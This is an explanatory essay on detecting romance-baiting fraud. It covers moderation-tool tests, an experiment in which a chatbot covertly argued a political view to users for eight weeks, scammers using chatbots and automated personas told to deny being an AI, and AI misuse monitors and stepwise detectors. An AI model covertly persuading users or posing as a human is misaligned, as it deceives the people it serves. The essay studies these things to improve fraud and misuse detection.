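Many developers use ready-made moderation tools to check the text entering and leaving their products. Gressel and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, which mainly target toxic and harmful speech, and Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that sorts text into hazard categories.

The researchers could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included only first contact and trust-building. The model followed themes from a real playbook, including flattery, invented tragedies, hints of wealth and dreams of a shared future. Three human experts reviewed 40% of the dialogues for accuracy. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 ordinary chats, 250 tax scams and 250 e-commerce scams in which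 a buyer claims to have overpaid and demands the difference back.

Each tool judged every turn separately, and one flagged turn was enough to flag the whole dialogue. The table shows the share of dialogues flagged and, in brackets, the share of those flags that were wrong.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% (0% wrong) | 0% | 0% |
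| E-commerce scam | 75.6% (2.65% wrong) | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% (100% wrong) | 18.8% (100% wrong) | 1.6% (100% wrong) |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% (100% wrong) | 0.4% (100% wrong) | 0% |

The paper calls the figure in brackets a false positive rate, but it is one minus precision. The actual false positive rate is the 0.4% or 0% in the bottom row.

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting dialogues, or 18.8%. The researchers count none of these as detections because the flagged messages were harmless and the tool had misread them. In one dialogue, it classed affectionate teasing about being awkward as harassment. A moderator reviewing that case would see an obvious mistake and close it, leaving the fraud undiscovered.

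The tool's mistaken flags fell in 47 romance-baiting dialogues and only one ordinary chat, but length could explain much of that gap. A seven-day dialogue has 210 to 350 turns, and a tool that misfired at random on about one message in 1,300 would flag roughly 19% of dialogues that long. An honest courtship of the same length, with as much teasing, might trigger it just as often. The study had no such comparison group.

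Llama Guard caught 244 of the 250 tax scams, which are short and full of urgency and threats, and about three-quarters of the e-commerce scams. So it can recognise fraud that is visible in the text, but it correctly flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues. The other two tools missed every scam of every kind, so their failure on romance-baiting shows only that they don't check for fraud.

Synthetic dialogues are an imperfect substitute for real ones, especially when the same model writes them and helps to check them. It is unclear whether fraud is easier or harder to detect in them than in real conversations. Real scammers make slips that a language model would not, but they also send long runs of small talk, whereas GPT-4.1 was told to include the playbook's hallmark tactics. The tools missed the fraud even though those tactics may have made it easier to spot.

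### Why one message is not enough

These results fit a more general argument that message-level monitoring must fail in the trust-building stage, however good the tool. It has three premises:

1. During trust-building, fraudsters send messages that honest people also send.
2. A message-level filter receives the message and nothing else.
3. A filter that receives the same text gives the same verdict, whoever sent it.

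The filter must therefore flag both the fraudster's message and the honest one, or neither. Changing the threshold only switches it between missing the fraud and flagging everyone who sends such a message.

The message "Have you eaten yet? I worry about you when you skip lunch" could be harmless or part of a manipulation campaign. A friend might send it to a colleague who has been ill. A novelist might get it from a chatbot after asking for a text from a doting girlfriend. A companion app might send it to a customer who pays for a virtual partner and knows that it is software. The worker behind Lin might also have it translated for Martin, and the playbook behind the dialogues contains a similar line, which tells the victim to put down the phone and eat.

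The friend has met the colleague, nobody receives the novelist's sentence as a real message, and the app's customer knows that a chatbot is writing. Martin is one of twenty people whom the worker is courting under a false name. None of these differences appear in the sentence itself, so a filter that blocked it would also block the three honest uses, and the worker could rephrase it.

The third premise is safe enough, since a tool that gave random verdicts would be no improvement. The first is too strong if it means that fraudsters and honest people send the same messages equally often. Another line in the playbook tells the victim to be good and go to bed "obediently", which few adults would write to a new friend, though some couples might as a joke. Such a message is slight evidence of fraud. The argument therefore shows that a single friendly message can almost never justify an accusation,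 but it doesn't settle whether many messages together could.

The second premise holds when a worker asks the model to translate one sentence, but not when the worker pastes in the whole chat to get a reply. It fails more clearly for an automated persona, whose program sends the model a false life story, a plan and instructions with each request. Gressel and colleagues tested the tools on the dialogue alone, so their results do not show whether a filter would flag those instructions. Novelists and companion apps also send invented life stories, and an app may well instruct its model to stay in character. But a schedule for winning someone's trust within a week, together with an order to deny being an AI, would be harder to explain innocently.

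### Whether a stronger judge would do better

The filter test may have used the wrong tools. Two of the three target abusive language, and the researchers did not try a general-purpose model as the judge, which would detect tone and implication far better than a toxicity score does.

*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could sort romance-scam messages into the stages of Whitty's model. Without context, GPT-4o correctly placed 13 of 14 messages from the stage in which the scam continues after the first payment. But those messages tend to mention money, and the prompt had already told the model to act as a romance-scam expert. Sorting scam messages into stages is also easier than telling them apart from honest ones. The study concludes that effective detection uses context.

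Providers have also moved towards stronger judges that read more than one message. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation so far. It then gives the type of harm, if any, and a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier labelled high priority.

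These figures cover misuse in general and measure agreement between two AI judges. If both judges consider a conversation harmless, it doesn't count as a miss. Both could easily consider a month of Lin's small talk harmless, so we can learn little from the 78% about slow campaigns.

Anthropic also runs a romance-scam test before each model launch. The company told Greenberg that the trial of its early-2025 model did not reflect its current safeguards, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that the test probably covers whole scams, including the investment pitch, rather than the trust-building stage alone. If they are right, a model could score 97% even if it helped build trust for five weeks and refused only when the pitch came in the sixth. That refusal would still be useful if fraudsters used the model for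 the pitch, but the compounds described in the interviews assign the pitch to senior staff.

A better judge would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would detect unusual wording that Llama Guard misses, and it could make much better use of a long conversation. But if its only input is the sentence about lunch, it has the same information about the sender as the weakest filter.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

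Chatbots are a concern in this stage only if slow, hidden influence works, and a large field experiment on politics suggests that it can be surprisingly weak. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

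The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

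Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose earlier chats offered more opportunities were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

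Although this effort was restrained, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Much of this does not apply to fraud. The chatbot in the experiment was an assistant that waited for users to bring up a suitable subject, whereas a fraudster poses as a friend or lover, starts conversations and steers them. The experiment also measured the average effect on everyone in the group. A scam compound drops people who seem unpromising and can profit from a handful of victims among thousands of contacts, so a fraud could be very lucrative even if its average effect were close to zero.

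The methods also differ. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot hid its purpose but relied on arguments about a real policy. Romance-baiting relies on a false identity and a fake account balance, and the experiment had no equivalent of either. The seven-day trial is closer to romance-baiting because its participants were deceived about who they were talking to, but it was far smaller and ended with a trivial request.

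The closest evidence on requests for money comes from charity fundraising. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This shows that a chatbot can persuade people to give money, but the donations were for a real charity, so the result doesn't measure how often fraud would succeed.

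The contrast between brief asides and sustained argument probably does carry over. Lin's passing mention of the uncle in week five would not by itself have persuaded Martin to send his retirement savings. The worker also had to discuss the investment at length and guide Martin through each deposit. The weeks of friendly chat made Martin willing to listen. Such chat can contain nothing suspicious, but the pitch has to describe the scheme in text that a provider, a platform or Martin's own phone might be able to scan.

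## How weak evidence adds up over many messages

A single friendly message almost never justifies an accusation of fraud, but Martin receives hundreds of them. If each is slightly more typical of fraud than of friendship, a detector that combines the evidence from all of them might identify fraud with high confidence, even if no single message looks suspicious. Statisticians developed methods for combining such evidence in the 1940s and 1950s, originally for quality control in factories. These methods are powerful when each observation adds new information, but messages from the same person often don't.

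### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the case is a campaign divided by its probability if the case is innocent. Suppose that good-morning greetings make up 6.3% of fraudsters' messages and 6% of honest people's messages to someone they have recently met. A greeting then has a likelihood ratio of 6.3 / 6 = 1.05. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 favours innocence. If Lin offered to meet Martin for lunch on Saturday, the ratio might be 0.2.

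A detector starts with the odds of fraud before it has read anything, then multiplies them by the ratio of each message:

odds after *n* messages = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1.05 is about 0.049, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.6. The detector can therefore keep one running total per conversation that rises with evidence of fraud and falls with evidence of innocence.

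Suppose there is one campaign for every 10,000 innocent conversations, and each message from Lin is 1.05 times as likely to appear in a campaign as in an innocent conversation. The odds become even after ln 10,000 / ln 1.05 messages, or about 189. At six messages a day, roughly the average pace of the scammers who wrote to Chatterbox, the detector would reach even odds in week five, when Lin first mentions the uncle and about two weeks before Martin sends his savings. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such ratios for honest courtship.

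### Why a long chat contains less evidence than it seems to

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the messages are independent, meaning that once we know whether the sender is a fraudster, reading one message doesn't help us predict the next. Real messages violate this assumption. An affectionate but honest man may send a greeting every morning for a year, and a detector that treats each greeting as new evidence counts the same personality trait 365 times.

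In a simple model, correlation between messages limits how much evidence they can add up to. Suppose a detector scores each message for how fraud-like it is, and the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the scores of any two messages in a chat have the same correlation, *r*, however far apart the messages were sent and whether or not the sender is honest. On average, *n* messages then contain only as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/*r*, however large *n* becomes.

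If the correlation between messages is just 0.02, any number of them provides at most as much evidence as 50 independent messages. Fifty independent messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, multiply the odds of manipulation by 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. Odds of 1 to 10,000 would rise to roughly 1 to 870, and more messages would not raise them much further.

| Messages read | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Equivalent independent messages at correlation 0.02 | Odds multiplied by, at correlation 0.02 |
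|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 189 | about 10,000 | 40 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | more than 10²¹ | 48 | 10.2 |

As the last row shows, a detector that treated the messages as independent evidence would put the probability of fraud close to 100% after 1,000 messages, when the evidence justified only a tenfold increase in the odds.

Assuming that all messages are equally correlated with each other is pessimistic in one way. If messages resembled those of the same week but not those of the next month, evidence would keep accumulating, but more slowly. The limit on the total evidence comes from whatever stays constant throughout the chat, such as the writer's personality.

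A detector can partly avoid the ceiling by looking for changes in the conversation. If it compares Lin's messages in week six with those in week two, a constant trait such as warmth cancels out. Evidence of change can keep growing after evidence from the general tone has stopped growing. A different kind of sign, such as a link to a trading site, also adds more evidence than another hundred greetings would.

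### Wald's test and the CUSUM rule

A detector also needs a rule for when to stop reading and decide. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed to keep collecting evidence until it is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. The user chooses two acceptable error rates: α, the chance of flagging an innocent case, and β, the chance of clearing a real campaign. These rates determine two approximate thresholds for the running total:

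- Flag the conversation if the total reaches ln((1 − β) / α).
- Clear it if the total falls to ln(β / (1 − α)).
- Between the two, read another message.

With a false-alarm rate (α) of 1% and a miss rate (β) of 10%, the thresholds for the total log-likelihood ratio are about 4.5 and −2.3. If messages are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the total would reach the upper threshold after 93 messages. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But a total of 4.5 multiplies the odds of a campaign by only 90, so if campaigns are as rare as 1 in 10,000, most flags would be wrong. And if the messages have a correlation of 0.02, most campaigns would never reach 4.5.

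Wald's test also assumes that a case is either fraudulent or innocent throughout. Lin's chat could look so ordinary in the first three weeks that the test clears it before the uncle comes up. Removing the lower threshold doesn't solve this, because the total keeps falling during the harmless weeks and the evidence from the pitch then has to offset that drop. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe the same problem in charts of surgeons' results, where a good record can "build up credit" that hides a later decline.

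The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes this credit by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln LR of the latest message)

Suppose that 100 friendly messages each lower the total by 0.05, each message of the pitch that follows raises it by 0.5, and the alarm is set at 3. An ordinary running total is at −5 when the pitch begins and takes 16 messages to reach 3. The CUSUM total is still at zero and takes only six.

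Steiner and Woodall compared a CUSUM chart with a chart that adds up expected minus actual deaths. They simulated a surgeon whose patients die at the expected rate of 10%, except for six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At that patient, the CUSUM chart was above its alarm limit in 100% of simulations, compared with 32% for the other chart. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to chatbots to catch users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns. If a conversation scores just below the alarm threshold, the system examines it more closely before deciding.

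Unlike Wald's test, CUSUM never clears anyone, so it will eventually raise a false alarm on almost any conversation that goes on long enough. In one example, Steiner and Woodall set the limit so that a surgeon with normal results would trigger an alarm about once every 1,300 patients. At the same rate per message, an honest couple who exchange 50 messages a day would be flagged about every 26 days.

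Sequential tests also depend heavily on what counts as normal. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied Wald's method to the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or only in 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. Studies of romance-baiting include no comparison group of honest courtships, so a fraud detector could easily face similar uncertainty.

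### Why the order of events is evidence

Adding up the ratios one message at a time ignores the order of the messages, which stage models suggest matters. Fraudsters build trust before they pitch an investment, while honest people might mention one at any time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots, where individually acceptable turns can interact to make a conversation unsafe.

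A model with hidden phases can capture this. Suppose a detector records, for each of four weeks, whether the other person steered the conversation towards investing. Honest people do this in 20% of weeks. Fraudsters do it in 10% of weeks during an initial bonding phase and in 70% during the pitch phase that follows. The detector can't observe the phase, and the pitch phase is equally likely to start in week two, three or four. The table compares two chats, one with investment talk only in the last two weeks and one with it only in the first two.

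| | Investment talk in weeks 3 and 4 | Investment talk in weeks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the pitch starts in week 2 | 13.2% | 0.63% |
| Probability if the pitch starts in week 3 | 39.7% | 0.09% |
| Probability if the pitch starts in week 4 | 5.7% | 0.27% |
| Average for a fraudster | 19.5% | 0.33% |
| Probability for an honest person | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.6 | 0.13 |

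The late talk makes fraud almost eight times more likely, while the early talk makes it almost eight times less likely. A detector that counted only the weeks would treat the two chats as identical.

Real scammers often break the strict sequence in this example, as Lin does, so a realistic model would have to allow a return to bonding, which would make the order less informative. The general method still applies, because CUSUM can handle dependent data if each likelihood ratio takes the earlier observations into account, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. In a chat, each ratio compares how likely a fraudster and an honest person would be to send the message, given everything said so far. The calculation is easy once those probabilities are known, but estimating them requires many complete conversations from both fraudsters and honest people.

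### Speed against errors

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a stream of random numbers whose average shifts at observation 500 by too little to notice by eye. With the CUSUM threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

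For a well-designed CUSUM on independent observations, the average delay is roughly ln(*T*) / *D*, where *T* is the average number of messages between false alarms and *D* is the average log-likelihood ratio of a message once the campaign has begun. If *D* is 0.049 and one false alarm per 10,000 messages is acceptable, the delay is about 189 messages. Allowing only one per million raises it to about 283. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore increases the delay by only half, whereas halving the evidence in each message doubles it. Improving the evidence usually shortens the delay more than loosening the threshold does.

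The best-known measures of early detection come from research on depression. In eRisk, a series of competitions that began in 2017, software reads Reddit users' posts in order and tries to identify the users with depression. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 task, in which a server released one discussion thread at a time for each of 102 depressed users and 807 others. Systems could wait before raising an alert about a user, but they could not withdraw it afterward.

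eRisk's original measure is ERDE, short for early risk detection error. It gives each user a cost and averages them, so lower scores are better. In the first competition, a missed case cost 1, a false alarm cost 0.13 (the share of depressed users in the test), and correctly leaving someone alone cost nothing. A correct alert after *k* posts cost 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*)), where *o* is a deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts. With a deadline of 50, an alert after 45 posts costs less than 0.01, and one after 55 costs more than 0.99.

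One criticism of that sudden jump is that the same deadline applies to people who post twice a week and people who post fifty times a day. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) shows that this can badly distort results. In the 2017 competition, systems received each user's posts in ten batches, so the deadline often passed before they could make their first decision. With a deadline of 5, a perfect system scored 10.60%, while one that found only 35% of the depressed users scored 10.61%. With a deadline of 50, the scores were 3.74% and 8.48%. The paper proposes basing the deadline on a percentage of each user's posts instead.

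ERDE's weights would also be unsuitable for accusing people of fraud. If software could decide after every post, flagging every user immediately would give an error of about 11% on the 2017 test with a deadline of 50 posts, while flagging nobody would give 13%, so accusing everyone would score better than accusing no one. That might be defensible if an alert led to an offer of help, but not if it led to a closed account.

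Since 2019, eRisk has also used latency-weighted F1, a measure from *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* (2018). It multiplies F1, which combines precision and recall, by a factor that falls as the median delay of correct alerts rises. It avoids ERDE's sudden jump, but it still measures delay in posts, and the median doesn't show how late the slowest alerts are.

Different measures can favour different detectors. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, tested several stopping rules on 179 users, 20 of them depressed. A rule trained to decide when to raise an alert did so at a median of round 6, with 16 false alarms and 3 missed cases. A more cautious rule waited until round 14 and had 13 false alarms and 2 missed cases. The cautious rule had a higher F1 score but almost twice the ERDE, an error measure that penalises late alerts, probably because some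 of its correct alerts came after the deadline of 50.

Studies of sexual grooming show that training can also make a detector flag chats too early. Datasets usually label a whole chat as predatory or harmless, so even a predator's first hello is labelled predatory. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, argue that such labels make detectors "jump to conclusions", and they train theirs to judge turn by turn when to flag a chat. A romance-baiting detector trained on whole chats could similarly learn to treat "Good morning" as a sign of fraud.

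It is also hard to define "early". *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) points out that when everyone in the data is already at some risk, the task is to recognise when someone crosses a critical threshold. The paper suggests that each user might need an individual deadline. For romance-baiting, the natural deadline is the first large payment. An alert after 200 messages is early if the victim sends their savings after 300, but useless if they sent them after 150. Timeliness would therefore be better measured by the share of the eventual loss that the victim has not yet sent than by the number of messages.

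### The perfect mimic

A fraudster's chat with one victim might be identical to a sincere courtship, even in its timing, until the request for money. Every message before the request would then have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the total would still be 0 after 10,000 messages. In the delay formula, *D* would be 0 and the delay infinite. A detector that sees only that chat could not flag the fraudster before the request without flagging sincere courtships equally often, even with a better model or a longer history.

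Real fraudsters are not perfect mimics, but people in two different groups can write similarly enough to defeat a detector. In Chiu's tests of depression detection, nine users without depression scored above 0.97 out of 1 because they wrote about depression with so much empathy. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30, even after hundreds of rounds.

Suppose the mimic is courting forty people at once under the same name. Each chat is still flawless, but an observer who can see all forty has strong evidence, since sincere people rarely court that many people at once. If half of campaign accounts and 1 in 10,000 innocent accounts did this, the likelihood ratio would be 5,000. No single chat contains this evidence, because it comes from the number of chats. The mimic could remove it by courting only one person, but would then lose the scale that makes the fraud profitable.

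The choice of what to observe can therefore matter more than the quality of the detector. Even an excellent detector on Martin's phone might have nothing to find until the pitch, while a platform that can't read the messages could notice the forty contacts. Observing a larger unit isn't always better, though. A model provider that sees all the users of a translation app under one developer account would expect to find thousands of courtships, so Lin's twenty would not stand out.

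The mimic could also use forty accounts with one victim each. Suppose each account has one slight oddity with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favour of fraud. If one operator ran all forty and the oddities were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.3⁴⁰, or about 36,000, which would turn odds of 1 to 10,000 into more than 3 to 1. But an observer can multiply the ratios only if there is reason to believe that one operator runs all the accounts. Otherwise, the oddities could belong to forty different people, and the evidence does not add up.

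## Detection within one conversation

Conversation-level monitoring uses the earlier messages of an exchange, so it could connect Lin's wrong-number text in week one with the uncle in week five and the trading lesson in week six. The best detector of this kind caught nearly every scam in its developers' tests. But those tests included no long, honest courtships, so they don't measure how often it would flag real couples.

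### Relationships and chat sessions

"Conversation" can mean a relationship or a chat session in a model provider's log, and the two rarely match. Martin's conversation with Lin is a relationship that lasts eight weeks and moves from text messages to a messaging app.

The worker behind Lin might keep one session open all day and paste in messages from all twenty targets, so that Martin's message about his bad knee appears next to another man's message about his divorce. The translation app might send every sentence as a separate request, so each session would hold one line of one relationship. If a senior colleague takes over for the pitch, they may start a new session from a different account, without the history. An automated persona comes closest to having one session match one relationship, because its program resends much of the earlier exchange with each request.

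Most detectors tested so far read both sides of a chat with a victim, as software on Martin's phone could. A chatbot provider would first have to sort the worker's requests by target, using names and other details, and still wouldn't see anything the worker wrote without the chatbot. Good results on victims' chats therefore don't show that a provider could find the same campaigns in its own logs.

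### Three ways to give a detector memory

GPT-4o's mistakes in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* show why a detector needs a record of earlier messages. Without context, the model recognised only 8 of 28 passages from the stage in which the scammer first asks for money, and placed the other 20 in the stage of repeated requests. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal whether it is the first or the fifth. The study didn't test how much context would help.

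The simplest form of memory is the full transcript, which the model rereads at every check. In a chat of 469 messages with a check after every third one, the model makes 156 checks and reads 36,738 messages, counting repeats. Doubling the length of the chat roughly quadruples the reading.

If the model reads only the last six messages at each check, it needs much less computation, and the total falls to about 930. But by week six, those messages no longer include the wrong-number text, the change of app or the mention of the uncle.

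As a compromise, the model can keep a short running summary of the conversation, update it at each check, and read it together with the latest messages. The total computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the chat. But the model must decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. For example, a summary might well omit Lin's remark on day 5 that her texts fail when she travels, because it sounds trivial at the time.

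Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, estimated how many tokens (the word fragments that models read) a detector uses when it rereads the transcript and when it keeps a running summary. For long romance frauds, rereading took an average of 2.12 million tokens per conversation, compared with about 94,000 for the summary. For short chats, with a median of 11 messages, the summary used about twice as many tokens as rereading. The longest single transcript was about 58,000 tokens. Today's large models can read that much at once, so for them the choice depends mainly on total token use, but it may be too much for a small model on a phone.

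### How the summary system works

Adnan and colleagues built their detector from several language-model steps:

1. Whenever the other person sends a message, a model looks for links, phone numbers and email addresses. If it finds any, further steps check whether they belong to the company the sender claims to represent, and a single-message detector judges the message.
2. After the third message, an "investigator" summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and sets a threat level.
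3. A conversation detector reads the summary, the latest messages and the results of any checks, and decides whether the exchange is heading towards a scam.
4. The investigator and the conversation detector run again after five more messages if the threat level is "none", and sooner if it is higher.
5. If either detector raises an alarm at any point, the conversation counts as a scam. Another model then writes short advice for the user.

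The text steps run on DeepSeek-V3.1, a freely downloadable model with 671 billion parameters, far too large for a phone. The researchers fixed all prompts and thresholds before the final test, so they could not tune the system to the test conversations.

### What the system caught

The first test used LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real conversations between its compiler and romance fraudsters who posed as army officers, doctors, oil workers and celebrities. The researchers removed everything after the fraud had succeeded or was discovered. The remaining conversations had a median of 469 messages, and the longest had 2,622. The system flagged all 83, at a median of message 6.

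The second test used ConScamBench-278, which the researchers assembled themselves. It has 150 innocent conversations and 128 scams of eight kinds, including 17 romance-baiting and 12 romance scams. Of the scams, 110 are real and ChatGPT wrote the other 18. The system caught 126 scams and wrongly flagged four innocent conversations.

The table compares the full system with simpler versions that use the same model.

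| Detector | Recall, ConScamBench-278 | False positive rate, ConScamBench-278 | Recall, LoveFraud02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with running summary | 98.4% | 2.7% | 100% |
| Full transcript, judged once | 96.9% | 1.3% | 97.6% |
| Last six messages, judged once | 60.9% | 0% | 48.2% |
| System without investigator and summary | 96.1% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Single-message detector only | 25.0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |

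The bottom row supports the case against monitoring each message separately. On LoveFraud02, the single-message detector found few of the frauds, and it needed more than 300 messages on average to detect the ones it found.

The comparison between kinds of memory is less informative. The recent-window version judged each chat only once, from its final six messages. A real detector would move the window along as the chat progressed and might catch an incriminating passage in the middle. On ConScamBench-278, the transcript version missed four scams and raised two false alarms, while the summary version missed two and raised four, for six errors each. The summary version had several chances to raise an alarm in each chat, which tends to increase both catches and false alarms. Some of the LoveFraud02 percentages, such as 7.1% of 83 conversations, don't correspond to a whole number, so small differences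 deserve little weight.

The LoveFraud02 result also provides little evidence about long memory. The system usually raised the alarm by message 6, when the last six messages were still the whole conversation. Even without the summary, it caught 95.2% of the frauds.

The result does show early suspicion, which may be easy to justify when a supposed general or film star writes to a stranger. Lin's question about a vet appointment is much less unusual. LoveFraud02 has no innocent conversations, so a detector that flagged every chat at message 6 would also have caught all 83.

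### What counted as an innocent conversation

The false positive rate of 2.7% comes from the 150 innocent conversations in ConScamBench-278, and few of them resemble a courtship. The researchers took 135 from public collections of dialogue, which include everyday small talk, hotel and restaurant bookings, and bargaining exercises. They wrote the other 15, such as a colleague's genuine request for gift cards, to look like scams at first.

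All four false alarms were wrong-number exchanges in which the stranger kept chatting. The paper's error analysis describes them as written to resemble scams. If all four were among the 15 handwritten conversations, the system wrongly flagged 27% of those and none of the 135 ordinary dialogues. The overall false-alarm rate would then depend almost entirely on how many difficult cases the researchers chose to include.

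Adnan and colleagues also wrote a harder set of 76 innocent conversations that open as scams often do. The system flagged five of them (6.6%), including two of the ten wrong-number chats. The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound on false alarms in actual use. This is hard to accept because their 95% confidence interval extends to 14.5%, and none of the eight categories in the set is online dating.

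The innocent chats in ConScamBench-278 are also short, with a median of 8 messages and a maximum of 32. The system checks an 8-message chat twice and a 469-message chat at least 94 times, and a single alarm flags the chat. If two checks produce a 2.7% error rate, each has an error rate of about 1.3%. With 94 independent checks at that rate, the system would flag about 72% of honest relationships with chats that long.

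The real figure could be much lower, because checks of the same chat are not independent. The system also raised no false alarms on the 36 innocent chats with 15 or more messages. But at six messages a day, 32 messages cover only about five days, so the test doesn't show whether the system would raise false alarms over a month of honest courtship.

The system missed two scams. One was a wrong-number exchange that ended early. The other was a romance-baiting chat that read like an ordinary friendship and never reached an investment, a payment, a link or a request for secrecy. Lin's messages from weeks two to four fit the second description.

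### Predicting when the demand will come

Results on PreScam, the collection of 11,573 scams that Sun and colleagues reconstructed from victims' reports, are less encouraging. In its main test, a model judges after each round of the conversation whether the scammer's next move will be the decisive one, such as a request for payment.

The table gives two measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a model scores a moment just before the decisive step higher than an earlier moment, so guessing would give 50%. The second is how many rounds before that step the warning comes, with each model's threshold set so that 10% of the earlier moments trigger a false alarm.

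| Method | AUC | Rounds of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Round number only | 77.6% | 1.76 |
| BERT, trained on PreScam | 83.4% | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained on the task | 69.9% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained on the task | 68.7% | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained on the task | 67.4% | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, untrained on the task | 63.3% | 2.03 |

BERT, a small language model from 2018, had the highest AUC. The four large models did worse than a rule that ignored the text and used only the number of the round.

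This comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models. The round-number rule was based on when the decisive step usually comes in the training data, while the large models had no such examples. The rule also benefited from victims' reports being short and quite uniform in length. Counting messages would be far less useful in a real chat, where trust-building can take days or years. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

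The warning times are measured in rounds, which are hard to convert into days. Martin might later report that a woman texted him by mistake, they became friends, she taught him to trade, and the site demanded tax. That account covers eight weeks in four rounds, so a warning two rounds ahead could come weeks before the demand, though for another victim it could come only minutes before.

### Why the two sets of results differ

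Adnan and colleagues tested whether a model could tell that a conversation was a scam, while Sun and colleagues tested whether it could tell when the scammer would make the decisive move. A model might do well on the first test and badly on the second.

The results in PreScam suggest that models are much better at recognizing the usual course of a scam than at predicting when its next stage will begin. To prepare a separate task, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label whether each partial conversation already looked like a scam. The published figures imply that it labeled about 85% of them that way, although its AUC for timing was only 67.4%. In the separate task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 79% of the details of the scammer's later actions.

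Recognising the scam would be enough to warn Martin. Timing would matter more to a bank deciding when to hold a payment.

LoveFraud02 preserves the actual messages, including hundreds of lines of small talk, whereas PreScam's text comes from victims' later summaries. Summarising probably makes the scams easier to recognise but removes most of the clues about timing.

Neither collection contains honest relationships. In PreScam, a "false positive" is a warning that comes too early in a real scam, so its 10% false alarm rate doesn't measure how many innocent people a detector would accuse.

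### Reading the bank's conversation with the victim

Another approach is to analyse what victims tell their bank. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) describe EARS, a system they built for calls in which bank staff ask a customer about a suspicious payment. It uses the customer's answers to identify the kind of scam, so that staff can give a specific warning.

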